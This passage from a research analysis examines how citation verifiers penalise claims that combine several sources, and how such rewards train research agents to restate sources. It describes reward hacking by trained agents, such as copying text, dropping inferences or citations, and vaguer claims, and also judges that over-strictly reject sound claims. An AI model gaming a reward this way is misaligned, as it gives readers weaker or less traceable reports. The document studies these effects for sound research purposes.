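The 4.6% is a share of all examples, including the many that need no aggregation. If only a tenth of the examples needed it, ClaimTrace would have failed on nearly half of those. But ClaimTrace is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might handle most of these cases. The figure is evidence that this error exists, but we can't use it to estimate how often current judges make it.

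*SynClaimEval* (2025) evaluates verifiers on a more demanding test, FinDVer, whose claims about long financial documents require reasoning across several sections. As in LLM-AggreFact, the evidence for each claim is in one document.

### Judges that want every part stated

A verifier can also connect the premises correctly and still reject the claim because no source states it. Rao and Callison-Burch call a related error "overcautiousness", defined as requiring explicit evidence for every component of a claim. It accounted for 41.4% of ClaimTrace's errors on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 25.0% of its errors on the mathematical claims. In one case, ClaimTrace rejected a claim about what the "1,000 genomes project" makes possible because the document didn't mention the number of genomes.

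Some of these rejections may be defensible. The definition includes cases where the document supports most but not all of a claim, and under a strict standard such a claim isn't fully supported. The 41.4% therefore includes both overly strict rejections and disagreements about the standard. It is also a share of errors, so it isn't comparable with the 4.6% for insufficient aggregation, which is a share of examples.

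Prompts can encourage the same behavior. *CompareDR* (2026) lets its judge accept joint evidence but tells it not to infer missing premises, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tells its judge to give a claim less credit when it can't decide between two verdicts. The judge in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), by contrast, may accept implied support and looks for evidence across documents when no single one is enough. The same deduction could score well under one of these prompts and badly under another.

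Part of a verifier's strictness comes from where developers set the cut-off score for accepting a claim. On Goo and colleagues' single-passage test, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims, about half as many as the most lenient verifier. But a supported claim had an 87% chance of scoring higher than an unsupported one with GPT-4o, nearly the same as the 88% chance with the lenient verifier. A lower cut-off would therefore let GPT-4o accept more supported claims, but also more unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues didn't test whether sound combinations of sources score higher than unsound ones, so a lower cut-off may not help with multi-source claims if both score near zero.

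A premise may also be missing from the sources because the writer took it for granted. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, examined this in REVEAL, a dataset of step-by-step answers from three language models. Human annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, one at a time, and found no support for 38.6% of the steps. The researchers examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were correct. Thirteen of the correct steps had relevant evidence but needed further reasoning or knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For six others, the evidence was irrelevant. Of the remaining two, one made two claims but had support for only one, and the other contained a name that was unclear out of context.

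The annotators had to judge each step strictly by the given paragraph, so these 13 steps weren't necessarily annotation mistakes. With a sample of only 40, they give a rough estimate of how often a true statement can fail this kind of check (13 out of 40, or 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 48%). The analysis didn't test how many of the 13 would have passed if annotators had read all the paragraphs together. Jacovi and colleagues attribute about half of the unsupported cases to imperfect retrieval and think the need to reason over several passages contributes only slightly.

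People also disagree about unstated knowledge. Jacovi and colleagues had five annotators label the steps in each answer, and set aside answers with any step on which no three chose the same label. They reviewed 199 of these disputed factual steps and found that world knowledge or general inference complicated 26% of them. Inference across several claims in the evidence complicated only 1.5%, but annotators who read one paragraph at a time had few chances to make such inferences.

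### What tests of recent judges measure

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often frontier judges reject sound claims that combine several sources, even when the judges have every source.

Leung and colleagues tested eight recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 pairs of one claim and one citation. The judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals. F1 combines false rejections and false acceptances, so two judges with the same score can err in opposite directions. Only 18.4% of the pairs were truly supported, so a false rejection was possible on only about 115 of them.

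*The Wisdom of the Loudest* shows that false rejections are hard to infer from disagreement between verifiers. Of 2,000 claims, MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, a language-model judge flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. MiniCheck alone therefore flagged about 20%. These could be false rejections by MiniCheck, false acceptances by the language-model judge, or some of each, and the paper treats neither verifier as authoritative.

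Human review can also show that an apparent false rejection was correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges flagged some answers that had avoided an error the researchers were trying to induce. Human reviewers checked 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. With only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms among such flags could still be as high as about 12%. The test wasn't about multi-source claims, but an agent's combinations can also contain errors that a quick reading misses. Verifiers also make the opposite mistake. *When Verification Fails* (2026) finds that models accept claims whose most prominent part is supported, even when the parts don't fit together.

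Researchers could adapt MiniCheck's method of generating data to measure how often verifiers reject a claim because it combines sources. They would put two premises in separate documents, then give a verifier both documents and a claim that follows from the premises together. They would also test a restatement of each premise against the same documents. If the verifier accepted 95% of the restatements and 80% of the sound combinations, the 15-point difference would measure the extra false rejections that come from combining. Researchers could also remove one premise at a time to check whether a verifier that accepts the combinations is using both documents. People would have to confirm that each combination is sound, because a model that wrote the labels could share the verifier's errors.

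## How the penalty pushes a trained agent toward restatement

If a citation reward scores sound syntheses (claims that combine sources or infer something from them) below restatements, training pushes the agent toward producing fewer syntheses. The strength of this push depends on what else the reward includes and how easily the agent can avoid the penalty.

### From a lower score to fewer syntheses

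Suppose an agent writes four reports about the pump company. Two contain only restatements and get a citation score of 1.0. The other two each contain eight restatements plus the deduction that the company made no X200 pumps in April 2025, which cites both A and B. Pair counting gives these reports a score of 8/10 = 0.8. If the citation score is the whole reward, the group mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO gives the restating reports an advantage of (1.0 − 0.9)/0.1 = +1 and the synthesizing reports an advantage of (0.8 − 0.9)/0.1 = −1.

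Each advantage applies to every token of its report, not just to the deduction. If all four reports contain the same eight restatements, each restatement occurs twice with an advantage of +1 and twice with −1, and the effects roughly cancel. The deduction occurs only with −1, so training makes it less likely. Other questions involve different companies and facts, but the low-scoring reports all combine sources.

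Shrinking the gap between 1.0 and 0.8 doesn't help if nothing else varies, because the division by the standard deviation removes its size. Suppose a share p of the reports in a group synthesize and lose g points each, while the rest lose nothing. The standard deviation is then g√(p(1 − p)), and g cancels out:

advantage of a synthesizing report = −√((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a restating report = +√(p/(1 − p))

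When half the reports in a group synthesize (p = 1/2), each of them gets an advantage of −1 and each report that restates gets +1, whether synthesis lowers the score by 0.2 points or 0.002. If only one report in 64 synthesizes, its advantage is about −7.9, so training discourages each remaining synthesis more strongly as syntheses become rarer. Once every report in the group restates, all the scores are equal and all the advantages are zero, so the reward neither discourages synthesis nor brings it back.

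Verifier errors do less harm when they affect all claims equally. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of claims of every kind lowers the scores of reports that synthesize and reports that restate by about the same amount on average, which adds noise to training without favoring either. If it wrongly rejects syntheses more often, it favors restatement on average, however many reports the agent writes.

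A single-source check gives sound and unsound combinations of sources the same verdicts, so training on those verdicts discourages both. The agent learns to avoid combining sources rather than to combine them correctly.

### How much better a synthesis has to be

Developers usually add a reward for quality, such as a rubric reward. Let w be the weight of the citation reward and 1 − w the weight of the quality reward, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A report with quality q and citation score c earns (1 − w)q + wc. If synthesis lowers c by 0.2 and raises q by Δ, it increases the total only if

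(1 − w)Δ > 0.2w, or equivalently Δ > 0.2w/(1 − w).

| Citation weight w | Quality gain at which synthesis breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011 |
| 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.086 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 |

A weight of 0.15 is realistic. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses it for a research agent, alongside a rubric weight of 0.70 and some smaller components. With those weights, the break-even gain would be about 0.043.

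In a rubric with ten equally weighted requirements, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, half a point on one requirement raises quality by 0.05. That gain more than offsets the penalty for the synthesis at w = 0.15. At w = 0.5, gaining full credit on two requirements would only equal the penalty.

A low citation weight therefore protects synthesis only if the rubric gives credit for it. Suppose the rubric gives credit for stating where the company makes X200 pumps and when the plant was closed. Separate restatements of A and B meet both requirements, and the conclusion deduced from them earns no extra credit, so Δ is zero. Any positive citation weight then favors restatement.

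With Δ at zero and w at 0.15, the deduction lowers the total reward by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 points. If the reports are otherwise equal, normalization scales this loss back up to advantages of +1 and −1. Real reports in a group differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect. For example, if the total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, losing 0.03 points lowers a report's advantage by 0.6.

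Putting too much weight on a citation reward can hurt an agent's performance. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters to give short answers, adding a citation-aware rubric reward with weights from 0 to 0.5. Overall performance peaked at a weight of 0.3 and fell at higher ones. The paper suggests that a larger weight distracts the model from finding the correct answer. Only attempts with a correct final answer could earn the extra reward, so the agent couldn't collect it by leaving the answer out. The experiment didn't measure synthesis.

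### Ways to avoid the penalty

Training can reinforce only what the agent writes, so ways of avoiding the penalty that are common in its early reports are reinforced more at first than rare ones.

The simplest way for the agent to avoid the penalty is to delete the inference. If someone asked whether the company could have shipped X200 pumps made in April, the report would no longer answer the question. A good rubric would detect this omission, but a citation check covers only the claims that remain.

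The agent can also restate A and B separately and let the reader combine them. This loses little if the two sentences are next to each other. But in a long report, Lund's role might be in a section on the company's plants and the closure in a section on the events of 2025, and a reader could easily miss the connection. Splitting is even less practical for an average over 30 plants, since the reader would have to calculate it from 30 figures.

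A third option is to keep the deduction and remove its citations. This avoids the penalty wherever the check ignores uncited sentences, and it can do so under more careful rewards too. In the DR Tulu recipe, Shao and colleagues convert the judge's rating of support into a number r of 1, 0.5 or 0. A second number, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A cited claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0. An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge decides it needs no citation and 0 otherwise.

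Suppose the judge rates the cited deduction as partially supported by relevant snippets. Its score is 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, so removing the citations raises the expected score if the judge is more than two-thirds likely to decide that the sentence doesn't need any. That is plausible if the deduction directly follows its two cited premises. If the judge would have rated the deduction as unsupported, removing the citations raises the expected score at any probability above zero. Without the citations, the reader loses the link between the conclusion and its evidence.

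Finally, the agent can cite a secondary page that already states the conclusion, such as a trade magazine article reporting that the company made no X200 pumps in April. This is sometimes an improvement, because the journalist may have confirmed the conclusion with the company. But if the journalist only combined A and B, the reader is one step further from the evidence, and the check doesn't test whether the article is correct. An agent that always relies on such pages can report only conclusions that others have already published.

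Some judge prompts favor restatement almost explicitly. The citation judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training research agents, receives the cited snippets and chooses among three levels of support. For full support, most of the statement's information should be supported by the snippet or extracted from it, and the two should be "almost identical". A copied sentence meets both requirements. The deduction isn't almost identical to A, to B or to the two together, though a judge that focuses on the first requirement might still accept it.

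Shao and colleagues mention that an agent can maximize citation precision by copying retrieved text verbatim. Their training method can penalize this with negative rubrics, criteria that a language model writes during training to discourage bad habits seen in the agent's recent answers. They don't report how often the copying occurred.

### Evidence from summarization

Researchers recognized that support scores were connected to copying before anyone trained research agents. The following studies used older models that summarized one short document at a time. They can show whether selecting or rewarding supported text changes how a model writes, but not the separate effect of checking several sources one by one.

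Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They argued that a system can easily game an entailment score by copying an article's first sentence, which the article always entails. They didn't test this, but they did test using an entailment model to choose among summaries from four systems. Human annotators found 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, meaning free of unsupported content, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 38.4 to 35.9. The drop doesn't show that the entailment model preferred uninformative summaries, since three of the four systems already had much lower ROUGE scores.

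Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked whether methods that make summaries more faithful do so merely by copying more. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. To find out how faithful a model would be at a given coverage without such methods, they sorted training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a control model on each. Three annotators then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

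The table shows their results on a dataset of news headlines. Loss Truncation drops training examples that are very hard for the model to predict, and DAE trains the model only on words that a factuality checker accepts. The last column is a straight-line estimate of a control model's faithfulness at the same coverage.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
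| Control, lowest coverage | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Control, highest coverage | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE were both more faithful than the ordinary model, but they also copied more, and neither was more faithful than a control with the same coverage. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE was more faithful than the controls.

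Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from extra copying, but their main results don't fully support this. Among the controls, moving from the ordinary model's coverage to Loss Truncation's adds only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, whereas Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points. Most of its gain may therefore have another source. The controls show only that a developer could have got the same faithfulness by training on more extractive summaries.

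The selector in the last row was the paper's own method. It took one summary from each control model, discarded those that a verifier rejected, and chose the remaining one that copied least. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than the ordinary model's and copied much less. When human judgments replaced the verifier, a similar rule reached 98% faithfulness at a coverage of 63.6%. Rewarding support therefore doesn't have to produce copying if the selection rule also favors original wording, but a citation reward that only averages verdicts doesn't favor it.

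Coverage is an imperfect measure of restatement, however. The deduction "The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025" takes five of its nine words from A and B, while the paraphrase "Lund was shut between March and June" takes only three of its seven from B. A model could therefore stop making inferences without changing its coverage, or change its coverage while making as many inferences as before.

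In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tested an entailment reward on a model of 11 billion parameters that already summarized BBC articles. The reward increased with the probability, estimated by an NLI model, that the article entailed the new summary. A second term penalized the summarizer for drifting from its original behavior. They trained one version with a strong drift penalty and another with a weak one, and the two versions also differed in how randomly they chose words.

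| | Original model | Strong drift penalty | Weak drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries accepted by the NLI model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Ratings that found the summary fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Ratings that found it captured the important content | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The reward made summaries shorter and closer to the article's vocabulary, but the model didn't start copying sentences. In the version with the weak penalty, density (roughly the average length of a copied stretch) rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

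Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose NLI verdict changed during training with the strong penalty, usually from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13 others, it had used a broader description, such as saying that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". A research agent could also escape a citation penalty by making its claims vaguer. It might write that the company's pump production "was disrupted" in spring 2025, which a lenient verifier could accept based on B alone.

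Human raters still preferred the trained models' summaries, and not only for their accuracy. The study doesn't report how many of the dropped details were correct, but the original model invented so much that removing details probably removed many errors along with any true statements. A research agent whose inferences are mostly sound could lose more correct claims under the same pressure.

When a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, was given the same kind of training, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the human-written ones. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking. They suggest that larger models are less prone to it, partly because the drift penalty uses the original model as its reference, and a large original model assigns a low probability to uninformative summaries.

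The difference between the first two rows of the table also matters for citation rewards. The NLI model accepted nearly 95% of the summaries produced after training with the weak penalty, while people found full support in 57% of their ratings. A majority of raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries, and 28 of those contained a small invention, such as a name, number or job title. The NLI model had accepted most of these. Training moves a model away from claims the verifier rejects, and these are only partly the same as the claims the sources don't support.

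### Evidence from cited answers

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions from five retrieved passages. This short question answering is closer to research reports because the answers cite several passages. One reward measured correctness by counting how many expected facts the answer contained, and two others measured citations. Citation recall used a joint check, in which an NLI model judged each sentence against all its cited passages together.

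Their citation precision reward doesn't penalize premises either. If the cited passages together support the sentence, a citation counts as useful when its passage supports the sentence alone, or when the other passages wouldn't support it without that one. The deduction about April needs both A and B, so both citations would get full credit with a perfect verifier.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used only some of the rewards. The model wrote several continuations after each sentence, a search procedure kept those with the highest reward, and the researchers trained the model on the best answers. The table gives the percentage of expected facts that the answers contained. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions answered by a list of names, and ELI5 has open questions that mostly ask how, why or what.

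| Dataset | Before this training | Correctness reward only | Citation rewards only | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 34.8% | 41.3% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| QAMPARI | 17.7% | 23.1% | 12.6% | 17.5% |
| ELI5 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 11.2% | 11.9% |

The QAMPARI result fits the prediction that a citation reward encourages omission. With only the citation rewards, the model gave fewer correct names than before, and its answers were 29% shorter than with only the correctness reward. Each extra name is another claim that could be rejected, so leaving it out is safer. Adding the correctness reward brought the score back to about where it started.

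Citation rewards don't always lead to omission. On ASQA, the citation rewards alone increased the number of expected facts in the answers, which were almost exactly as long as with the correctness reward alone. Learning to base answers on the passages may have helped the model find facts it had previously missed.

Huang and colleagues read a sample of 30 responses from their most fully trained model and noted that its answers had become more extractive, but they didn't measure by how much. If they're right, this happened under a joint check that gives premises full credit. Copying is the safest way to pass any check of support, so replacing a single-source check with a joint one would probably remove only part of the pressure toward restatement. Their error percentages for the sample are consistent with 19 errors, including ten misreadings of a single passage and two incorrect combinations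 of several. The low number of combination errors could mean that the model combined passages well or that it rarely did so.

The closest test for research agents comes from the DR Tulu project. Shao and colleagues split a training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and report that they performed comparably. This is mild evidence against a large effect on overall quality. But the reward judged all of a claim's snippets together, the branches shared their earlier training, and an agent could write fewer syntheses without its overall performance changing.

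The finished DR Tulu model also shows that citation rewards and synthesis can coexist. It was tested on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants, partly on whether its reports stated how several sources relate to each other. It did substantially better on this measure than the untrained model it was based on, when both had the same search tools. However, it had also learned from a stronger model's example answers and from rubric rewards, either of which could have outweighed any pressure from the citation reward.

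The advantage formula gives good reason to expect that judging sources separately would reduce synthesis. As of October 2026, however, no published study appears to have tested this directly by training research agents that differ only in whether the citation reward is based on judging sources separately or together. A suitable experiment would keep the starting model, questions, verifier and rubric the same, and have people count the sound multi-source claims in each agent's reports.

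## Checking all the cited sources together

Checking a claim against all its cited sources together is the direct remedy for penalizing claims that draw on several. But one verdict on the whole set doesn't show which sources contributed. Liu and colleagues point out that a system could score well on support by citing every page on the internet for every sentence. Some benchmarks therefore add a second score for the individual citations, and a sound claim drawn from several sources can still lose points on that score.

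### Recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions from 100-word passages and cite up to three passages per sentence. The verifier, written φ, is an NLI model that outputs 1 if a text entails a sentence and 0 if it doesn't. For a sentence s with the cited set C, the first score is citation recall:

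recall = 1 if C isn't empty and φ(all of C, s) = 1, otherwise 0

The second score, citation precision, depends on whether a citation is "irrelevant". A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- (a) φ(c, s) = 0, so c doesn't support the sentence alone.
- (b) φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other citations suffice without it.

A citation gets a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. ALCE averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Huang and colleagues used the same test for their citation precision reward.

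A and B together entail the pump deduction, so recall is 1. Neither entails it alone, so condition (b) fails for both and precision is 2/2. A report with eight restatements and the deduction therefore gets full marks on both scores, whereas pair counting gave it 8/10.

ALCE also rejects the unsound claim that output of X200 pumps rose 25%. Checking each source separately can't distinguish this claim from the deduction. If the agent adds E, which reports a shortage in July, to the deduction's citations, precision drops to 2/3, because E doesn't support the deduction on its own and A and B together support it without E.

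To test the verifier, Gao and colleagues had annotators read all the passages cited for a sentence and decide whether together they fully supported it. The verifier matched 85.1% of these judgments. It rejected 82.3% of the sentences that annotators found insufficiently supported, and 84.2% of its rejections were correct. These figures imply that it falsely rejected about 13% of the supported sentences. The false rejection rate could be much higher for deductions, since ALCE's questions don't cover multi-hop or mathematical reasoning, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

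A different verifier could also give quite different scores. Goo and colleagues ran three verifiers on 300 cited sentences. Of the citations each verifier flagged, another verifier accepted 60% to 80%. The verifiers judged one passage at a time, but pooling the passages wouldn't make a strict verifier agree with a lenient one.

Gao and colleagues also used the joint score to choose among four ChatGPT answers to each question, keeping the one with the highest recall. This raised measured recall by 10.2 points on a sample of ELI5 questions and 8.6 points on a sample of ASQA questions, but annotators confirmed only 8.9 and 4.6 of those points, respectively. Over the full datasets, the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as before, so selecting for joint support didn't noticeably favor emptier answers.

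Joint scoring doesn't give extra credit for synthesis, however. Gao and colleagues answered each ASQA question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. These answers scored 98.7% for both recall and precision but contained only 18.9% of the expected answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. A separate correctness score is needed to catch this. Liu and colleagues may have seen a similar effect in commercial products. Across four AI search engines, citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with how useful people found the answers, though this is weak evidence with so few engines. The researchers suspect that the most precise engines were copying or closely paraphrasing web pages.

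### When a second source lowers the score

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues describe a flaw in ALCE's precision score. It affects claims that need several sources when more than one source supports the same part of the claim.

Suppose the agent finds F, a newspaper report that also says Lund stayed closed from March to June 2025. It writes the conjunction "The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps and stayed closed from March to June 2025" and cites A, B and F. The set supports the claim, so recall is 1, but the precision test gives these results:

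- **A:** It fails alone, and B and F don't suffice without it, so it isn't irrelevant.
- **B:** It fails alone, and A and F suffice without it, so it's irrelevant.
- **F:** It fails alone, and A and B suffice without it, so it's irrelevant.

Precision is 1/3, although removing both "irrelevant" citations would leave the closure without a source. If the agent also finds a second source for Lund's role as the only X200 plant, any one of the four citations can be removed without losing support for the claim, so precision falls to 0/4.

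This penalty doesn't apply to restatements. A sentence that reports only the closure can cite B and F and get 2/2, because each source supports it on its own. Gao and colleagues chose not to require a minimal set of citations because human writers often cite extra sources to make a claim more credible. Their rule allows extra citations for a restatement but penalizes them for a conjunction or a deduction. The distortion is milder than with pair counting, because the agent can keep the claim and avoid the penalty by citing one source for each premise.

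The human evaluation gives some idea of how often this happens. When a sentence's cited sources together fully supported it, annotators credited each citation that gave full or partial support. By that standard, only 66.1% of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant were actually irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute the relatively high rate of false flags to the verifier's inability to recognize partial support.

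Liu and colleagues had already used a rule that avoids this problem. Their annotators labeled each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation that gives full support always counts as correct. One that gives partial support counts if the cited sources together fully support the sentence and none does so alone. A, B and F each support part of the conjunction, so all three count.

This rule is harder to apply to the deduction because Liu and colleagues define partial support as support for some of the information in the statement. A and B are premises for the statement, not parts of it, so an annotator who follows the definition closely should label both "no support", for a precision of 0/2, even while agreeing that the two sources together fully support the claim. A more generous annotator might label them partial support because they're obviously useful, so the score would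 depend on how the annotator interpreted "partial".

It is also hard to automate. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to detect partial support and got poor results.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, proposed a fix that needs only yes-or-no verdicts. They count a citation as relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if some subset of the other citations supports the sentence only when this citation is added. A and B both qualify because neither is sufficient alone but the two together are. F qualifies in the same way as B. The conjunction gets 3/3, and so does the deduction with the same three citations.

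The next table compares the rules. It assumes that the verifier is perfect and that annotators label the deduction's premises "no support". T is a trade magazine article that states the whole conjunction.

| Claim | Citations | Pair counting | ALCE | Liu and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A, B | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| Deduction | A, B, E | 0/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
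| Deduction | A, B, F | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Conjunction | A, B | 0/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Conjunction | A, B, F | 0/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Conjunction | A, B, T | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

The last row is a matter of taste. A reader who wants few citations needs only T, while one who doesn't trust a trade magazine will want A and B. Qian and colleagues don't take a side; they report both their own precision score and ALCE's.

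Anyone implementing their rule should follow the wording rather than the printed formula. The formula leaves out the condition that the other citations be insufficient without the new one. Without that condition, E would count as relevant to the deduction, because A, B and E together entail it. The formula also uses a subset sign that, read strictly, excludes the full set of other citations. For a claim with two citations, that leaves only the empty set, so A and B would each have to support the deduction alone.

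The published scores suggest that this matters in practice. Any citation that passes ALCE's test also passes the rule as worded, so the new precision should never be lower than ALCE's for the same answers. Yet precision fell from 80.5% to 72.9% for one fine-tuned model, Qwen2-7B, on a set of web questions. Either Qian and colleagues computed something other than the rule they describe, perhaps the printed formula, or they averaged the two scores differently. For GPT-3.5 on ELI5, precision rose from 24.9% to 47.2%. Part of that rise could come from giving credit to padding, so it may be larger than ALCE's false penalty.

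### Minimal evidence groups

A checker could look for the smallest sets of sources that support the claim, instead of scoring citations. Li, Chen and colleagues developed a method for this in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024). They start from a claim and a list of evidence pieces, such as sentences. A set of pieces fully supports the claim if together they entail all of it, and partially supports it if they entail only part. A minimal evidence group is a fully supporting set with no redundant pieces and as few pieces as possible.

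For the conjunction with sources A, B and F, the minimal groups are {A, B} and {A, F}. Qian and colleagues' rule credits all three sources because each belongs to at least one of these groups. If a source completes an insufficient set, it must remain after all unnecessary members are removed, because the set was insufficient without it. Qian and colleagues' rule and Li and colleagues' method differ when the minimal groups have different sizes. With T on the list, Li and colleagues' method returns only {T}, because {T} has one source and the other groups have two.

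Their algorithm works upward from single pieces:

1. A language model judges whether each piece gives full, partial or no support.
2. If any piece gives full support, the algorithm returns every piece that does and stops.
3. Otherwise, it discards the pieces that give no support and merges the partially supporting ones into pairs. A second prompt filters out pairs whose members are redundant.
4. The model judges the pairs in the same way. The algorithm keeps merging partially supporting sets, increasing the size by one each time, until it finds full support or reaches a size limit.

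Li and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 on 528 claims from WiCE, a dataset built from Wikipedia, and 268 biomedical claims from SciFact. The table gives exact-match precision, which counts a predicted group as correct only if it is identical to one that human annotators chose.

| Method | WiCE | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the smallest group in a single prompt | 0.456 | 0.243 |
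| Judging each piece alone, then pooling the partial ones if none suffices | 0.568 | 0.479 |
| Bottom-up search | 0.640 | 0.591 |

The bottom-up search scored highest, but more than half of its advantage over the single prompt came from judging the pieces one at a time, which the method in the middle row also does. Testing combinations added 7 points on WiCE and 11 on SciFact.

Step 3 causes trouble for joint entailment because it discards unsupportive pieces. Li and colleagues justify this with the principle that every nonempty smaller part of a minimal group partially supports the claim. That holds for conjunctions, where each member supplies something the claim asserts, but not for the deduction. A model that applies the definitions as a strict annotator would labels both A and B "no support". The algorithm then discards them and never tests the pair, even though {A, B} meets the definition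 of a minimal evidence group.

A model that applies the labels loosely might still credit them. The prompt describes partial support as covering part of the claim and needing other evidence to complete it, and a model could label A that way. But this label is the least reliable one. Li and colleagues tested the model on sets with known labels and found F1 scores for partial support of 0.464 on WiCE and 0.085 on SciFact, where it identified only about 4 of 42 partially supporting sets. They attribute this to the label's vague definition and a likely lack of such examples in the model's training data.

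Li and colleagues' benchmark results barely reflect this problem because few of the claims need several pieces of evidence. On WiCE, the smallest group of supporting sentences that people chose for each claim averages 1.31 sentences. Since every group has at least one sentence, at least 69% of the claims need only one. Li and colleagues also used a version of WiCE that splits claims into simpler ones, which removes many conjunctions before the claims are checked. We can't tell from the average how many of the multi-sentence groups involve deduction.

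Finding minimal groups is also difficult in theory. Li and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of pieces of evidence grows. Their proof treats a claim as a list of units and each piece of evidence as covering some of them, so finding the fewest pieces that cover every unit is the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. They consider their algorithm too slow in the worst case for a production system and recommend it for building datasets.

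That warning matters more for a search through dozens of retrieved sentences than for a citation check, where the agent has already chosen a few sources. Five sources have only 31 nonempty subsets (2⁵ − 1), so a checker can test every one without the pruning that loses A and B.

### Verifier calls and long pages

Checking whether the whole set supports the claim takes one call to the verifier, but deciding which citations contributed takes more. ALCE's precision test needs a verdict on each source alone and on the set with each source removed in turn. For three citations, these verdicts and the recall test cover all seven nonempty sets, so Qian and colleagues' rule needs no extra calls. For five citations, ALCE needs 11 calls, while testing every set needs 31. For ten, the numbers are 21 and 1,023.

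The number of tokens processed also grows with page length. If a claim cites five web pages of 5,000 tokens each, the verifier processes 25,000 tokens to reach the joint verdict. ALCE's full procedure includes each page in six calls, or 150,000 tokens in total, and testing every set of pages includes each page in 16 calls, or 400,000 tokens. A developer who cares mainly about unsupported claims can stop after the joint verdict. Others could run the precision test on only a sample of claims.

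A small verifier may not be able to process five pages at once. ALCE largely avoided this by using short passages, but combined passages can still be too long. *ALiiCE* (2024), an evaluation method for citations in the middle of sentences, describes a case in which they exceeded the NLI model's input limit. Truncation might then remove evidence, or the remaining text might interfere with the verifier's judgment. *ALiiCE* uses the positions of a sentence's citation markers to split it into smaller claims and applies ALCE's tests to each one, so the verifier has less text to process.

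On answers that contained such citations, ALCE gave higher recall and lower precision than *ALiiCE*. For GPT-3.5's answers to ASQA questions with five passages, recall was 80.4% under ALCE and 75.4% under *ALiiCE*, and precision was 67.2% and 74.2%, respectively. The recall gap could mean that the verifier accepts too much when given more passages at once. It could also arise if the model put citation markers in the wrong place, or if one part of a sentence depended on a source cited for another part. In those cases, the pooled passages may support the whole sentence even though the passages cited for one part don't support that part.

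Splitting the pages into chunks would separate premises again, as with the older verifiers. Summarizing the pages first is another option. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, do this in MR DRE, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can revise their reports after feedback. Its citation check works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims from the report, each with all the web addresses cited for it.
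2. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarizes each cited page separately, aiming for about 20% of its original length.
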